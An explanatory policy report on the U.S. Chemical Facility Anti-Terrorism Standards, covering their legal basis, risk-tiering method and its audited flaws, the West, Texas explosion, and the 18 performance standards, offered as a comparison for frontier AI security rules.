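# The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, their 2023 lapse, and what they suggest for frontier AI security rules

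## What was CFATS, and why did Congress ask for performance standards?

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were the federal security rules for high-risk U.S. chemical facilities. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued them in April 2007, and they stayed in force until July 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire. They could apply to any site that held enough of a listed chemical, including warehouses and fertilizer distributors as well as chemical manufacturers. The rules named 18 security outcomes and let each facility propose how to achieve them. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They can state what a developer's security must achieve or list the measures it must install.

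### The danger, and the gap in federal law

American governments had regulated chemical safety for decades, but their rules addressed accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required plants with certain chemicals to plan for accidental releases, and more than 15,000 facilities filed such plans in 1999. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protected the workers inside. Neither program addressed deliberate releases. Members of Congress were worried about these before September 2001, according to *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea, 2013), a Congressional Research Service report. After the attacks that month, several states began to regulate plant security themselves, and Congress took up the question again.

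DHS came to divide the danger into three kinds. An attacker might release chemicals on site, for example by blowing open a tank so that toxic gas drifts over the nearest town. Someone might steal chemicals, or buy them under false pretenses, and use them to make a bomb or poison elsewhere. Or someone might sabotage or contaminate a material so that it causes harm later. For example, some substances give off poisonous gas on contact with water.

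In all three cases, much of the damage falls on people who have no say in the plant's security budget. A U.S. House committee report observed that chemical facilities often stand in densely populated areas. In a press release when it published its first draft of the rules, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) warned of severe consequences for the health of nearby citizens and for the national economy. The owner of a bombed plant loses the plant and may face lawsuits, but the neighbors bear the deaths and injuries. With theft the gap is wider, because the owner may lose only a few drums of product while the explosion happens in another city. An owner who considers only the company's own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

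That argument implies that companies will spend too little on security, not that they will spend nothing. Many companies did invest after 2001, some under trade association codes such as the American Chemistry Council's Responsible Care Security Code. From 2003, the Department of Homeland Security worked with the industry on voluntary measures and paid for some protection outside facility fences. Its advance notice of the rules, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2006), acknowledged "significant capital investments" by companies but reported the Secretary's conclusion that voluntary efforts alone would not protect the country. Voluntary codes did not bind companies that declined to join, and apart from certain port facilities overseen by the Coast Guard, the federal government had no power to make most chemical sites take security measures.

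### Section 550

DHS began asking Congress for that power in 2005. Congress granted it in the autumn of 2006, in Section 550 of the bill that funded the department for the following year. DHS described the section as a "compact two-page set of mandates". Representative Joe Barton of Texas chaired one of the two House committees responsible for the subject. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006), he supported the provision but regretted that Congress was settling the matter in a spending bill.

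The statute, reproduced in full in an archived DHS document, *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security six months to issue rules "establishing risk-based performance standards for security of chemical facilities". The rules were to apply only to facilities that the Secretary judged to present high levels of security risk. Each of these had to assess its vulnerabilities and then write and carry out a site security plan, and the Secretary had to review every assessment and plan. DHS could inspect facilities, fine any that disobeyed an order, and ultimately order them to stop operating. Only the Secretary could sue a facility to enforce the law, and the plans were not made public.

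Six months was very little time compared with the Clean Air Act, which, as DHS pointed out, had allowed two years for a first list of dangerous chemicals and three for the regulations on accidental releases. Congress also meant the authority to be temporary. It would end three years after enactment, on 4 October 2009, by which time a fuller law was supposed to replace it. No such law passed by then, and Shea describes how Congress extended the program through a series of spending acts and stopgap resolutions. Short renewals continued after the original text was replaced, until Congress failed to pass one in 2023.

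Section 550 put five groups of facilities out of DHS's reach under the program:

- facilities covered by the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which include many chemical sites at ports and on waterways
- public water systems
- wastewater treatment works
- facilities that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy owns or operates
- facilities subject to regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

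Barton defended the first three by arguing that other federal programs already protected ports and drinking water, and that DHS might end up setting drinking water standards "under the guise of security regulations". This was a reasonable answer for ports, where the Coast Guard had an enforceable security regime, but a weaker one for water. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2019) cites a 2011 DHS estimate that the water exemptions left out 6,000 high-risk facilities, more than the 3,355 that CFATS covered at the end of 2018. Water utilities replied that an order to cease operations would leave a town without drinking water, sanitation or fire protection. That is a good argument against that particular penalty, but it has less force against the standards themselves.

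The law was so short that it also left gaps, including whether states could set stricter rules. On the day of the debate, Representative Peter King of New York, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, assured a colleague that the provision would not override state law. But Barton stated in the same record that the negotiators had deliberately left out any protection for state law because they did not want a patchwork of programs. Congress settled the point in its spending act for fiscal year 2008, which let states set stricter rules unless their law was in "actual conflict" with the federal one.

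### Two ways to write a standard

An outcome-based standard states the result a regulated firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how, while a prescriptive standard states the measures the firm must take. Section 550 uses the usual legal term for an outcome-based standard, "performance standard". Shea gives the example of a performance standard that might require a facility to secure its perimeter, where a prescriptive one might dictate the height and type of the fence. "Risk-based" meant that a more dangerous facility needed stronger protection to meet the same standard.

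Congress asked for performance standards and also barred DHS from insisting on particular measures, such as a fence. Under Section 550 the Secretary may not disapprove a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure", but may disapprove one that fails to satisfy the standards. DHS copied the ban into its own rule. In practice an official could tell a company that its perimeter was too easy to cross, but not that it had to build a wall. ASIS International's *Complex Rules Present Compliance Challenge* (2009) explained the law to security managers in these terms.

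The Coast Guard's port rules were also mostly performance-based, but it faced no such limit and could specify measures, according to *Get ready to comply with new security mandates* (2007) in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. DHS asked the public whether it should borrow several of the Coast Guard's provisions, on matters such as access control, restricted areas and monitoring. Most respondents objected, and one chemical industry association argued that the provisions were the kind of mandatory measures that Section 550 ruled out. DHS agreed and dropped the idea in its final rule, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007). Another commenter wanted the rule to refer to a published technical standard for installing electronic security systems. DHS answered that it could not mandate specific measures and would address such standards in non-binding guidance.

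The main reason for this restraint was that facilities vary. A refinery, a university laboratory and a farm supply store may all hold dangerous chemicals, but a fence that suits one may be useless at another. CISA, the DHS agency that later ran the program, gave the same reason and added that flexibility lets a facility choose the most cost-effective measures. Chemical Processing reported that DHS estimated the cost at $8.5 billion in present value over 2006–2015, assuming 5,000 high-risk facilities. Companies that had already spent money on security also had reason to want flexibility, because a fixed list of measures might have made them replace equipment that worked. In addition, a standing executive order directed federal agencies to prefer performance standards.

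Most commenters on the draft liked the approach, but the critics' objections deserve weight even though they were in the minority. Some feared that officials would arbitrarily apply standards that were open to interpretation. Others expected companies to set a security budget first and then accept whatever risk remained. If every plan looked different, reviewers would struggle to compare similar sites. Several commenters also complained that the draft contained no measure of success. One proposed scoring every facility's vulnerability by a common method and expressing the standards as scores, so that companies would spend money where each dollar reduced vulnerability the most.

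DHS replied that the standards set a non-arbitrary threshold that applied regardless of a company's budget, and that a single online system for all submissions would limit the variation between them. It did not adopt the scoring proposal. DHS said a facility's vulnerability assessment and tier would give the owner "an indication" of its level of risk. That indication does not measure how much safer the facility has become.

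### The dispute over safer chemicals

The sharpest disagreement was over "inherently safer technologies", the industry's term for making a plant less dangerous by holding less of a chemical, using it at a lower concentration, or replacing it with something milder. Advocacy groups, labor unions, academics, state agencies and some members of Congress urged DHS to make companies at least analyze such options and report on them in their security plans. They argued that guards and barriers only make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a safer chemical limits the harm if it does succeed. A company that switched might also save much of what it would otherwise spend on guards and barriers.

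Industry groups and their allies in Congress objected to requiring safer technology on several grounds. Some called it an environmental idea that had no place in a security rule. One association warned that a mandate could shift risk instead of reducing it, or restrict the production of certain chemicals. The Congressional Research Service singles out a more practical objection, that every plant and process is complicated in its own way and the government would have had great difficulty writing requirements that were both useful and feasible. Barton objected to giving DHS any say over feedstocks, processes and products. "One environmental protection agency is enough," he told the House. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who said some New York nightclubs were harder to get into than some chemical plants, thought the whole chemical provision weak and blamed Republican deference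 to the industry.

The practical objection seems the strongest of these. An inspector can judge whether a gate would stop a truck far more easily than whether a factory could run on a different solvent. But this is only a reason not to order a specific substitution, and some advocates asked only for an analysis. The owner's limited share of the harm also matters, because a safer chemical mainly benefits the neighbors.

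DHS decided that a safer technology was a "particular security measure" under the ban, so it could not reject a plan for lacking one. This was a natural reading of the text, though perhaps not the only possible approach. A different outcome-based standard could in principle have limited the number of people a release might harm and let the company choose between smaller tanks, another chemical and another site. It is uncertain whether Section 550 would have allowed this, and DHS did not try it. Instead, the department described the purpose of the standards as reducing vulnerabilities.

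Because the program regulated facilities according to the chemicals they held, companies still had an incentive to cut their stock or change their processes, which could move them to a lower tier or out of the program altogether. DHS promised to check that such changes reduced risk and did not just move it into the surrounding community. The Congressional Research Service reports that hundreds of facilities made such changes without being legally required to. The count alone does not show how many would have made them anyway for business reasons.

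### The regulatory cycle and the main dates

A facility with more than a threshold quantity of any of 322 listed chemicals first reported its holdings through an online questionnaire, the Top-Screen. DHS then decided whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. A high-risk facility had to assess its vulnerabilities, the results of which could change its tier, and write a site security plan. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, DHS issued a letter of authorization if the plan looked adequate on paper, then sent inspectors, and issued a letter of approval only after the inspection. Once the plan was approved, the facility had to carry it out, and inspectors returned to check that it did.

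| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | Congress passes the Maritime Transportation Security Act, which covers ports |
| 4 October 2006 | The President signs Section 550 into law |
| 28 December 2006 | DHS publishes draft rules for comment |
| 9 April 2007 | DHS publishes the CFATS rule, which takes effect on 8 June |
| 20 November 2007 | DHS publishes the final list of 322 chemicals |
| May 2009 | DHS issues guidance on meeting the 18 standards |
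| 4 October 2009 | Original expiry date; Congress extends the program repeatedly from here on |
| 2014 | Congress replaces Section 550 with a fuller law, again with an end date |
| January 2019 | Congress extends the program to April 2020 |
| July 2023 | The authority lapses |

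## How did the government decide which facilities were high-risk?

DHS sorted facilities in stages to release the less dangerous ones before the expensive work began. Most facilities with listed chemicals filled in one questionnaire, and DHS then told them they had no further duties. It assigned each of the remaining few thousand to one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the highest risk. A sorting mistake could leave a dangerous site unregulated or make a low-risk one pay for protection it did not need.

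### From the threshold to the final tier

The government first screened facilities by the amount of each chemical they held, much as some AI laws screen models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Each of the 322 chemicals of interest had its own threshold quantity and minimum concentration. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives two examples. A facility had to report butane, which can catch fire if it escapes, once it held 10,000 pounds. The threshold for oxygen difluoride, which someone might steal to use as a weapon, was 15 pounds.

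A facility that came to hold a reportable amount had 60 days to complete the Top-Screen questionnaire, according to a Department of Homeland Security fact sheet on tiering. It was part of the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), the web portal where companies also submitted later assessments and security plans. It asked where the facility was, which chemicals it held, how much of each, and how it stored them. Software scored the answers, and about 80 percent of facilities left the process at this point.

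The others received a preliminary tier and had to complete a security vulnerability assessment, which identified the site's critical assets and analyzed how exposed they were. DHS reviewed the assessment and then released the facility from the program or gave it a final tier. A facility that changed its chemical holdings had to go through the scoring again, which could change its final tier. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), DHS generally wanted a new Top-Screen every two years from facilities in Tiers 1 and 2, and every three years from the rest.

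By December 2018 about 40,000 facilities had filed a Top-Screen, and the Department of Homeland Security had judged 3,355 of them, or about 8 percent, to be high-risk. About 5 percent of those were in Tier 1, which comes to fewer than 200 sites in the whole country. When the program lapsed in 2023 it covered about 3,200 facilities. The tiers were bottom-heavy from early on, as the count for January 2013 in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) makes clear:

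| Final tier, January 2013 | Facilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (highest risk) | 117 | 3.4% |
| Tier 2 | 406 | 11.6% |
| Tier 3 | 1,040 | 29.8% |
| Tier 4 | 1,932 | 55.3% |
| Total | 3,495 | 100% |

Another 900 or so facilities had only a preliminary tier at that date, five and a half years after DHS began reviewing Top-Screens.

### Three models of an attack

DHS meant its risk score to combine three estimates. Consequence is the harm a successful attack would do, threat is the likelihood that someone attempts one, and vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempt succeeds. The details of the calculation are sensitive or classified, but GAO has described its general form. DHS used three models, one for each danger it had identified.

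For release, DHS estimated the risk to the people living around the facility. For theft or diversion (acquiring a chemical by deception), it assumed a terrorist would use the chemical wherever it would do the most harm. For sabotage, it assumed a terrorist would mix water with a chemical from the facility to make a toxic cloud at an unspecified place, and estimated the risk to a medium-sized U.S. city.

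The choice of model strongly affected which sites looked dangerous. A remote location limits the harm from a release because few people live nearby, but it doesn't reduce the harm from chemicals that are stolen and used in a bomb in a city. A small rural distributor could therefore rank above a much larger plant. As of January 2013, about 90 percent of the facilities with a final tier were in the program because of the risk of theft or diversion. The risk of a toxic release accounted for no more than a tenth.

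### What the first method left out

In 2013, GAO compared this scoring method with DHS's own rule and the National Infrastructure Protection Plan, the department's general framework for managing such risks. Both called for considering all three elements of risk, but GAO found that DHS had covered only part of the first and little of the other two.

When DHS scored the consequences of an attack, it counted human casualties but not economic harm. Its rule defined high-risk facilities partly by the damage an attack might do to critical economic assets, but a plant did not score higher for being the only supplier of an important product. Officials of the Infrastructure Security Compliance Division (ISCD), the DHS office that ran CFATS, told GAO that at the start they could not collect or process the data they needed. DHS had also announced in November 2007 that it would postpone including economic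 harm. GAO was not entirely persuaded, because the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration, also parts of DHS, had included economic data in some of their assessments.

ISCD used no threat estimates for the 90 percent of facilities in the theft category. Officials argued that nobody can predict where a thief will use a stolen chemical, and that the analysis might cost more than it was worth. The point about location is fair, but it doesn't explain why ISCD estimated threat in the sabotage model, where the location was just as unknown. For the remaining facilities, ISCD relied on five-year-old threat data for metropolitan areas. DHS updated those data every year for another program, and ISCD officials said they hadn't known theirs were out of date.

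The omission of vulnerability is the strangest, because DHS required every facility with a preliminary tier to assess it. Facilities had to report how easily an attacker could get in, how well the guards could respond, and what protected the computer systems. ISCD then ignored the answers when it set the final tier. Officials explained that companies supplied the information themselves and tended to overstate or understate their vulnerability. They still thought the exercise useful because it made companies think about their weak points before writing a security plan, and they intended to consider vulnerability when they reviewed plans and inspected sites. For most facilities that was still years away in 2013, when GAO estimated that clearing the backlog of plans would take another seven to nine years.

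If every facility is treated as equally attractive to terrorists and equally easy to attack, the ranking depends only on the consequences of an attack. For nine in ten facilities, the tier therefore depended on estimated casualties. This was a defensible starting point, since mass casualties were the main reason for the program. But it meant that DHS treated a chemical in small, portable containers much like the same amount in a tank that thieves could not move.

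There is also a good argument for leaving guards and fences out of the score. A facility that moved down a tier by improving its security might then be free to remove the improvements. GAO does not report ISCD making this argument, but ISCD officials did tell GAO that they did not expect to change a facility's tier because of its efforts to reduce risk. The argument does not apply to more permanent features, such as an underground tank, and DHS later began to count these.

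### The scoring error of 2010–2011

DHS also made mistakes applying its method. In May 2010, program staff discovered that the software had put about 250 facilities in the wrong category, according to The Washington Times (2012). According to a memo by House committee staff, a DHS official made a "conscious decision" not to report the error to upper management. Rand Beers, the under secretary responsible for the program, told the committee that he first heard of the problem in June 2011.

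According to GAO, the officials who oversaw the contract for running the release model told ISCD managers in February 2011 that the model contained incorrect data about high-risk chemicals. That is nine months after the newspaper's date for the discovery, but the two accounts could both be correct if staff knew about the error before managers did. ISCD corrected the model in June 2011, about 13 months after the newspaper's date and about four months after GAO's.

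The correction moved about 250 facilities to a lower tier, and about 100 of these later left the program. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2011) reported that DHS had assured companies that none of the affected facilities would move to a higher tier. The error had therefore made DHS overstate the danger at these sites, and some companies had done vulnerability assessments and security planning that the law did not require of them.

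The delay seems more worrying than the error itself. Companies could not recalculate their own scores because DHS kept the method largely secret, to avoid giving terrorists a list of the best targets. Outsiders therefore had little chance of spotting a fault in the model and depended on officials to report one. The department's inspector general reviewed the episode in 2013 as part of a wider investigation and found, among other things, that DHS had handled the tiering errors ineffectively and that the tiers might still be flawed (Chemical Facility Security News, 2013).

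By then ISCD had found a second defect. In September 2012 officials told GAO they were confident that the correction had made the release model more accurate. The next month they reported that the model had left out population density for about 150 facilities outside the continental United States, in places such as Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Guam. This was a basic omission for a model designed to estimate harm to the surrounding population, but it had little practical effect. ISCD first thought that up to 11 facilities might change tier. It later reduced the number to two and expected both to keep their tiers because of other chemicals on site.

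### Testing what companies reported

ISCD distrusted companies' answers about their own security, but it accepted their answers about the equally important "Distance of Concern". Facilities with toxic chemicals that might escape had to report this distance, which was the radius within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. ISCD used it to work out the area at risk, the number of people living there, and the likely number of deaths. A company that reported half the true distance would reduce the calculated area to a quarter, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius.

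In 2015 GAO tested how accurate these distances were. It drew a simple random sample of 475 facilities from the 36,811 that had filed a Top-Screen by early January of that year, and found 91 with toxic chemicals above the threshold. For each of the 91, it entered the facility's reported chemical, quantity and terrain into RMP*Comp, the online EPA calculator that DHS had told facilities to use, and compared the result with the distance in the facility's Top-Screen.

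GAO concluded that more than 2,700 of an estimated 6,400 facilities with a toxic release threat, or 44 percent, had misreported the distance over which a release could cause serious harm. Both counts are cautious because they are the lower ends of 95 percent confidence intervals. GAO's central estimates, in footnotes, were 4,173 of 7,749 facilities, or about 54 percent. An estimated 2,384 of the 4,173 had reported too short a distance, which would make them look less dangerous than they were.

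The remaining errors overstated the danger, which companies trying to escape regulation would not do. Confusion is a likelier explanation for many of the errors. Many facilities already used the same calculator for EPA's rules on accidental releases. Those rules let them account for dikes, enclosures and drains that would contain a spill. DHS did not allow this because it was concerned with deliberate releases, so a company that copied its EPA figure into the Top-Screen would report too short a distance.

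GAO's main example was a facility with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia that reported a distance of 0.9 miles when it should have reported at least 2.4. That error shrinks the area at risk to about a seventh. Chemical Facility Security News repeated the calculation and could not get 0.9 miles, with or without dikes. It suggested that the company had entered only the amount in its largest tank, as EPA's rules required, rather than the total on site, which DHS wanted. It also pointed out that GAO could establish only a minimum distance, because the Top-Screen did not record whether the ammonia was liquefied, or how, which the calculator needs. Depending on those details, the correct distance for the same facility could be 2.4, 6.5 or 8 miles.

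The number of facilities miscategorized as a result is less clear. The distance was one of several inputs, and ISCD argued that an error in it would not necessarily change the outcome. When ISCD ran corrected distances for GAO's sample through its own software, it found one facility that it might have miscategorized. Extrapolated to all filers, that suggests about 85 facilities, but because the estimate rests on a single case, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 543. GAO had no access to the software and could not check the result.

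The more important weakness was that ISCD verified Top-Screen answers only for facilities it had already judged high-risk. Inspectors could therefore correct a company that had overstated its danger, an error that cost the company money. But if a company understated its danger enough to be screened out, ISCD would probably never contact it again, and an error that put the public at risk would go uncorrected.

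### West, Texas, and the facilities that never filed

The Top-Screen could only sort facilities that filed one. In April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer storage and distribution business in the town of West, Texas, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. GAO later put the death toll at 15. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), his testimony to a House subcommittee that August, GAO director Stephen Caldwell reported that the explosion injured more than 200 people and severely damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes, along with three schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex. Investigators had not determined the cause of the fire by July 2013, and nobody has shown that it was a terrorist attack.

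Ammonium nitrate was on the CFATS list, partly because bomb-makers can use it, as a domestic terrorist did in Oklahoma City in 1995. But the facility in West had never filed a Top-Screen, and DHS had not noticed. At a congressional hearing, the director of CFATS said that the regulated community was large and always changing, and that DHS relied on facilities to meet their reporting obligations. According to Caldwell's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2014), a later statement to a Senate committee, a witness from the American Chemistry Council suggested that the business was an "outlier", meaning a company that stores or sells chemicals without belonging to the established chemical industry. The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because such companies are also the least likely to hear about a new federal rule through a trade association.

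Other agencies did know of the facility. EPA's accident program covered its ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate, so the company had analyzed the consequences of a gas leak but not of an explosion. Even if the company had reported to CFATS, the explosion might still have happened, because the program's standards concerned deliberate attacks and DHS might have placed the site in a low tier or none. But the case does show that a facility could hold enough of a listed chemical to devastate a town without DHS knowing it existed.

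On the day of the August hearing, President Obama ordered federal agencies to share information about chemical facilities. ISCD compared its records with EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed not to have complied. Nearly half, 1,571, had already filed but were flagged because the two agencies' records differed. Several hundred more had closed, were exempt, no longer held enough of a listed chemical, or did not reply. The remaining 1,056 had to file. By April 2015, ISCD had judged 24 of them high-risk and was still assessing 44 others.

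Those 24 amount to 2.3 percent of the late filers, a much lower share than among facilities that had filed without prompting. This suggests that most facilities missing from the system mattered little to the program. But a comparison with EPA's list cannot find facilities that EPA does not know about. ISCD had also asked all 50 states for their lists, and only 14 responded. One of them, California, sent details of more than 46,000 facilities, more than had ever filed a Top-Screen. GAO concluded in 2015 that nobody knew how many facilities had failed to report.

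### The 2016 method

DHS began to repair its scoring in 2013. It commissioned a peer review from the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute, a research center it funded, and the reviewers agreed with GAO on several points. According to Caldwell, they found that the method treated risk inconsistently across attack scenarios and did not deal adequately with vulnerability. They made 44 recommendations. In 2014 Congress replaced the original CFATS statute with a law that required DHS to consider threat, vulnerability and consequence, including possible economic consequences, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

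The new method came into use in October 2016, together with a rewritten Top-Screen. The published outline of it from the Department of Homeland Security lists the kinds of facts that now counted:

- **Consequence:** the amount, concentration and toxicity or explosive energy of the chemical, the terrain, and the number of people who might be exposed.
- **Vulnerability:** built-in features that make an attack harder, such as underground storage, stronger tanks, or containers too large to carry off.
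- **Threat:** the particular chemical and the way the facility ships it, in light of advice from the intelligence agencies.

The list does not include guards, fences or alarms, or anything economic. DHS did have Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research laboratory, develop a model of economic harm, and GAO accepted this as an answer to its criticism. Most of the method is not public, so it is hard to tell how much weight DHS gives the economic model, if any. Sandia also verified the whole method, finishing in January 2017, three months after DHS had begun to use it.

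In response to GAO's test of the reported distances, DHS stopped asking companies for the distance and calculated the area at risk itself from the facts they supplied. Its staff also began checking nearly every Top-Screen by hand before DHS issued a decision, including those from facilities later found not to be high-risk. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 submissions from 1,799 facilities, mostly for common mistakes such as a wrong flammability rating. DHS also identified the 158 facilities with toxic chemicals that could do the greatest harm and had reassessed all of them by April 2018. GAO reported in 2019 that DHS had carried out its recommendations on risk scoring and self-reported data.

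DHS then applied the new method to everyone. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 facilities, of which 26,828 had gone through the old method and 2,367 were new to the program. It judged 3,500 of them to be high-risk. That is 12 percent, compared with the 8 percent given earlier, because the 40,000 facilities in the earlier figure include many that had once filed but no longer held enough of a listed chemical to be reassessed. The results for facilities that were high-risk under either method were as follows (the first row comes from subtracting the other groups from GAO's total):

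| Result of the reassessment | Facilities |
|---|---|
| High-risk before, same tier | 1,001 |
| High-risk before, different tier | 1,345 |
| High-risk before, no longer high-risk | 430 |
| Assessed before but not high-risk, now high-risk | 889 |
| New to the program and high-risk | 265 |

Only 36 percent of the roughly 2,800 facilities that already had a tier kept it. Part of this turnover came from changes in what facilities held. DHS attributed the rest to better estimates of how much harm a given amount of stolen chemical could do, where people live around a plant, and how dangerous certain ingredients for chemical weapons are. The new method's results deserve more trust because it used more of the relevant facts and had been through outside review, though no attacks took place that could test either method.

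On that view, the 889 facilities in the fourth row are the most troubling result. DHS had reviewed them before, in some cases perhaps as early as 2007, and required nothing more of them. The 2010 error caused a scandal because about 250 facilities had been regulated too strictly. More than three times as many seem to have faced too little regulation, some for years, and their companies had no reason to complain.

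By May 2018, DHS had dealt with or was working on 39 of the reviewers' 44 recommendations. The other five concerned which chemicals the program should cover and how, and DHS could not act on them without amending the regulation. It had asked for public comments on possible amendments in 2014, but by July 2018 it had not proposed any, and facilities were still using the original list of chemicals for their reports.

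## What did the 18 standards require, and how was a plan judged?

Once a facility had its final tier, it had to write a site security plan showing how it would meet 18 standards. The standards were the same for every facility, and most were only a sentence long. The tier determined how well a facility had to meet them. DHS described the levels it expected in a long, non-binding guidance document. The binding details were in the plan, which the company wrote and DHS approved.

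### The 18 standards

The table keeps the numbering of the Department of Homeland Security rule but groups the standards by purpose.

| Purpose | Standard | What the facility had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people out | 1. Perimeter | Secure and monitor the edge of the site |
| | 2. Site assets | Secure and monitor restricted areas and likely targets inside it |
| | 3. Access | Check identities, and screen or inspect people and vehicles as they enter |
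| | 4. Deter, detect and delay | Notice an attack early and slow it down until help arrives |
| Controlling chemicals | 5. Shipping, receipt and storage | Secure and monitor hazardous materials at each of these points |
| | 6. Theft and diversion | Deter people from stealing chemicals or getting them by deception |
| | 7. Sabotage | Deter sabotage by insiders |
| Cyber | 8. Cyber | Deter cyber sabotage, including unauthorized access to process controls |
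| Personnel | 11. Training | Train staff and hold exercises and drills |
| | 12. Personnel surety | Check identity, criminal history, right to work and terrorist ties |
| Response | 9. Response | Write and practice an emergency plan, with help from local police and first responders |
| | 13. Elevated threats | Add protection when the general threat rises |
| | 14. Specific threats | Deal with any particular danger DHS identifies at the site |
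| | 15. Reporting | Report significant incidents to DHS and local police |
| | 16. Incidents and suspicious activities | Identify, investigate and record them |
| Management | 10. Monitoring | Keep security equipment working, test it and record the results |
| | 17. Officials and organization | Make particular officials responsible for security and compliance |
| | 18. Records | Keep appropriate records |

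Some of the standards describe a result, such as deterring theft, while others describe management work, such as training staff and keeping records, that may or may not lead to a good result. Standard 12 is more specific and lists four checks. The rule let DHS add standards, but there were still 18 when the program lapsed.

Every high-risk facility had to address all 18 standards, though addressing one could take very little work. A site with no computers had nothing to do under standard 8, and a site with no chemicals worth stealing had nothing to add under standard 6. One measure could also serve several standards, as a perimeter fence could help with standards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Guards could help with nearly all 18, but DHS doubted that guards alone would fully satisfy any of them.

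Standard 4 sets out the idea behind most of the physical security. A fence rarely stops a determined attacker for good, so sites aim to notice the attack early and delay it until guards or police arrive. DHS's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) illustrates this with a Sandia National Laboratories timeline of the same imaginary attack on two sites. At the site without perimeter barriers or sensors, nobody notices the attack until the sixth minute, when the attackers break through the inner wall or fence around their target, and responders arrive too late to prevent some damage. At the better-protected site, staff detect the attackers at the outer fence, and responders arrive in time.

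### The 2009 guidance

A security manager cannot work out how much to spend from an instruction to "secure and monitor the perimeter." DHS therefore released draft guidance in October 2008, received about 30 sets of comments, and issued the final version in May 2009. It has a chapter for each standard, which explains the standard's purpose, describes measures that might help, and ends with a table of "metrics" for the four tiers.

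Most of the metrics are descriptions rather than measurements. DHS expected an "extremely vigorous" perimeter system in Tier 1 and a "vigorous" one in Tier 2, and used neither adjective for Tiers 3 and 4. The probability that an intruder would get in unnoticed should be "extremely low" in Tier 1, "very low" in Tier 2 and "low" in Tier 3, while the Tier 4 entry gives no probability. A few standards, such as record-keeping, had the same target for more than one tier.

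A footer on every page states that the document "does not establish any legally enforceable requirements". This disclaimer followed from the ban on requiring particular measures. DHS explained that a facility that met every metric would probably comply with the rule, but a facility that missed one would not automatically be in breach. Officials would judge each plan as a whole, in light of the facility's risks.

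The draft had contained more numbers. According to DHS's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards*, companies objected to figures such as the percentage of vehicles to inspect, the time allowed for reporting a cyber incident, and the frequency of cyber audits. DHS agreed that readers might mistake these for requirements, so it removed the numerical benchmarks from the metrics, except those already in the regulation.

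Other commenters wanted more precision. Several asked what separated "vigorous" from "extremely vigorous". One asked DHS to adopt a published federal definition of a computer system's boundary, arguing that nobody could determine compliance if each facility drew its own. DHS clarified a few terms, such as "asset" and "restricted area", but rejected the boundary definition and said it had left many terms undefined to give facilities the most flexibility.

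These were reasonable answers to the complaint about prescription, but they made the guidance harder to apply. A Tier 2 manager could learn that the chance of an unnoticed break-in should be "very low", but not whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. The commenter's point about boundaries also seems sound, because a company that leaves a vulnerable computer outside its boundary can look secure on paper while an attacker uses that computer to get in.

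### One standard at two sites

The perimeter standard is a good one for comparing the tiers, because almost everyone can picture what it involves. This is what DHS suggested for the top and bottom tiers:

| Aspect | Tier 1 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result | The site thwarts most intrusions | The site delays some intrusions |
| Barrier | Severely restricts or delays entry; for example, a fence to industry standards with a clear strip on each side | Reduces the possibility of entry; for example, a fence to industry standards |
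| Vehicles | Very unlikely to force a way in anywhere a vehicle attack is possible; for example, bollards or ditches, and a winding approach to the gate | Less likely to force a way in at the normal vehicle entrances; for example, ditches or other barriers |
| Distance from a vehicle bomb | Enough distance, or other protection, that a bomb is extremely unlikely to compromise a critical asset | Not applicable |
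| Monitoring | Continuous, around the whole site or each critical asset; works in complete darkness, bad weather and power cuts; alerts a post that always has someone on duty | Detects intruders in the areas with critical assets; for example, by security patrols or by cameras and sensors |

The suggested fence is the same in both columns. Most of the extra effort in Tier 1 goes into stopping vehicles and making sure somebody notices an intruder at once.

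Suppose a chemical plant is in Tier 1 because it has a large tank of toxic gas near a town. Attackers could release the gas where it is stored by hitting the tank from outside the site, so the plant needs a wide secure area. It might build a fence with cleared ground on both sides, dig ditches where a truck could leave the road, and put sensors and cameras along the whole boundary. Staff would watch the cameras day and night, and the system would have backup power.

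A Tier 4 university laboratory on an open campus would probably be in the program because of the risk of theft. Facilities generally did not have to count chemicals listed as toxic, flammable or explosive release hazards if they used them in a laboratory under qualified supervision, but this exemption did not cover chemicals listed for theft. For some chemical weapons, the reporting threshold was a combined total of 100 grams.

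DHS allowed a facility to draw its secure perimeter around the critical asset alone, so the university could secure one storeroom instead of fencing the campus. The storeroom's walls and locked door would be the barrier, and a door alarm or regular patrols by campus police would provide the monitoring. No vehicles enter the storeroom, and the requirement for distance from a vehicle bomb did not apply in Tier 4. The laboratory would put more effort into other standards. It might keep containers in locked racks, track every gram in an inventory, and run background checks on the staff who order chemicals as well as those who handle them.

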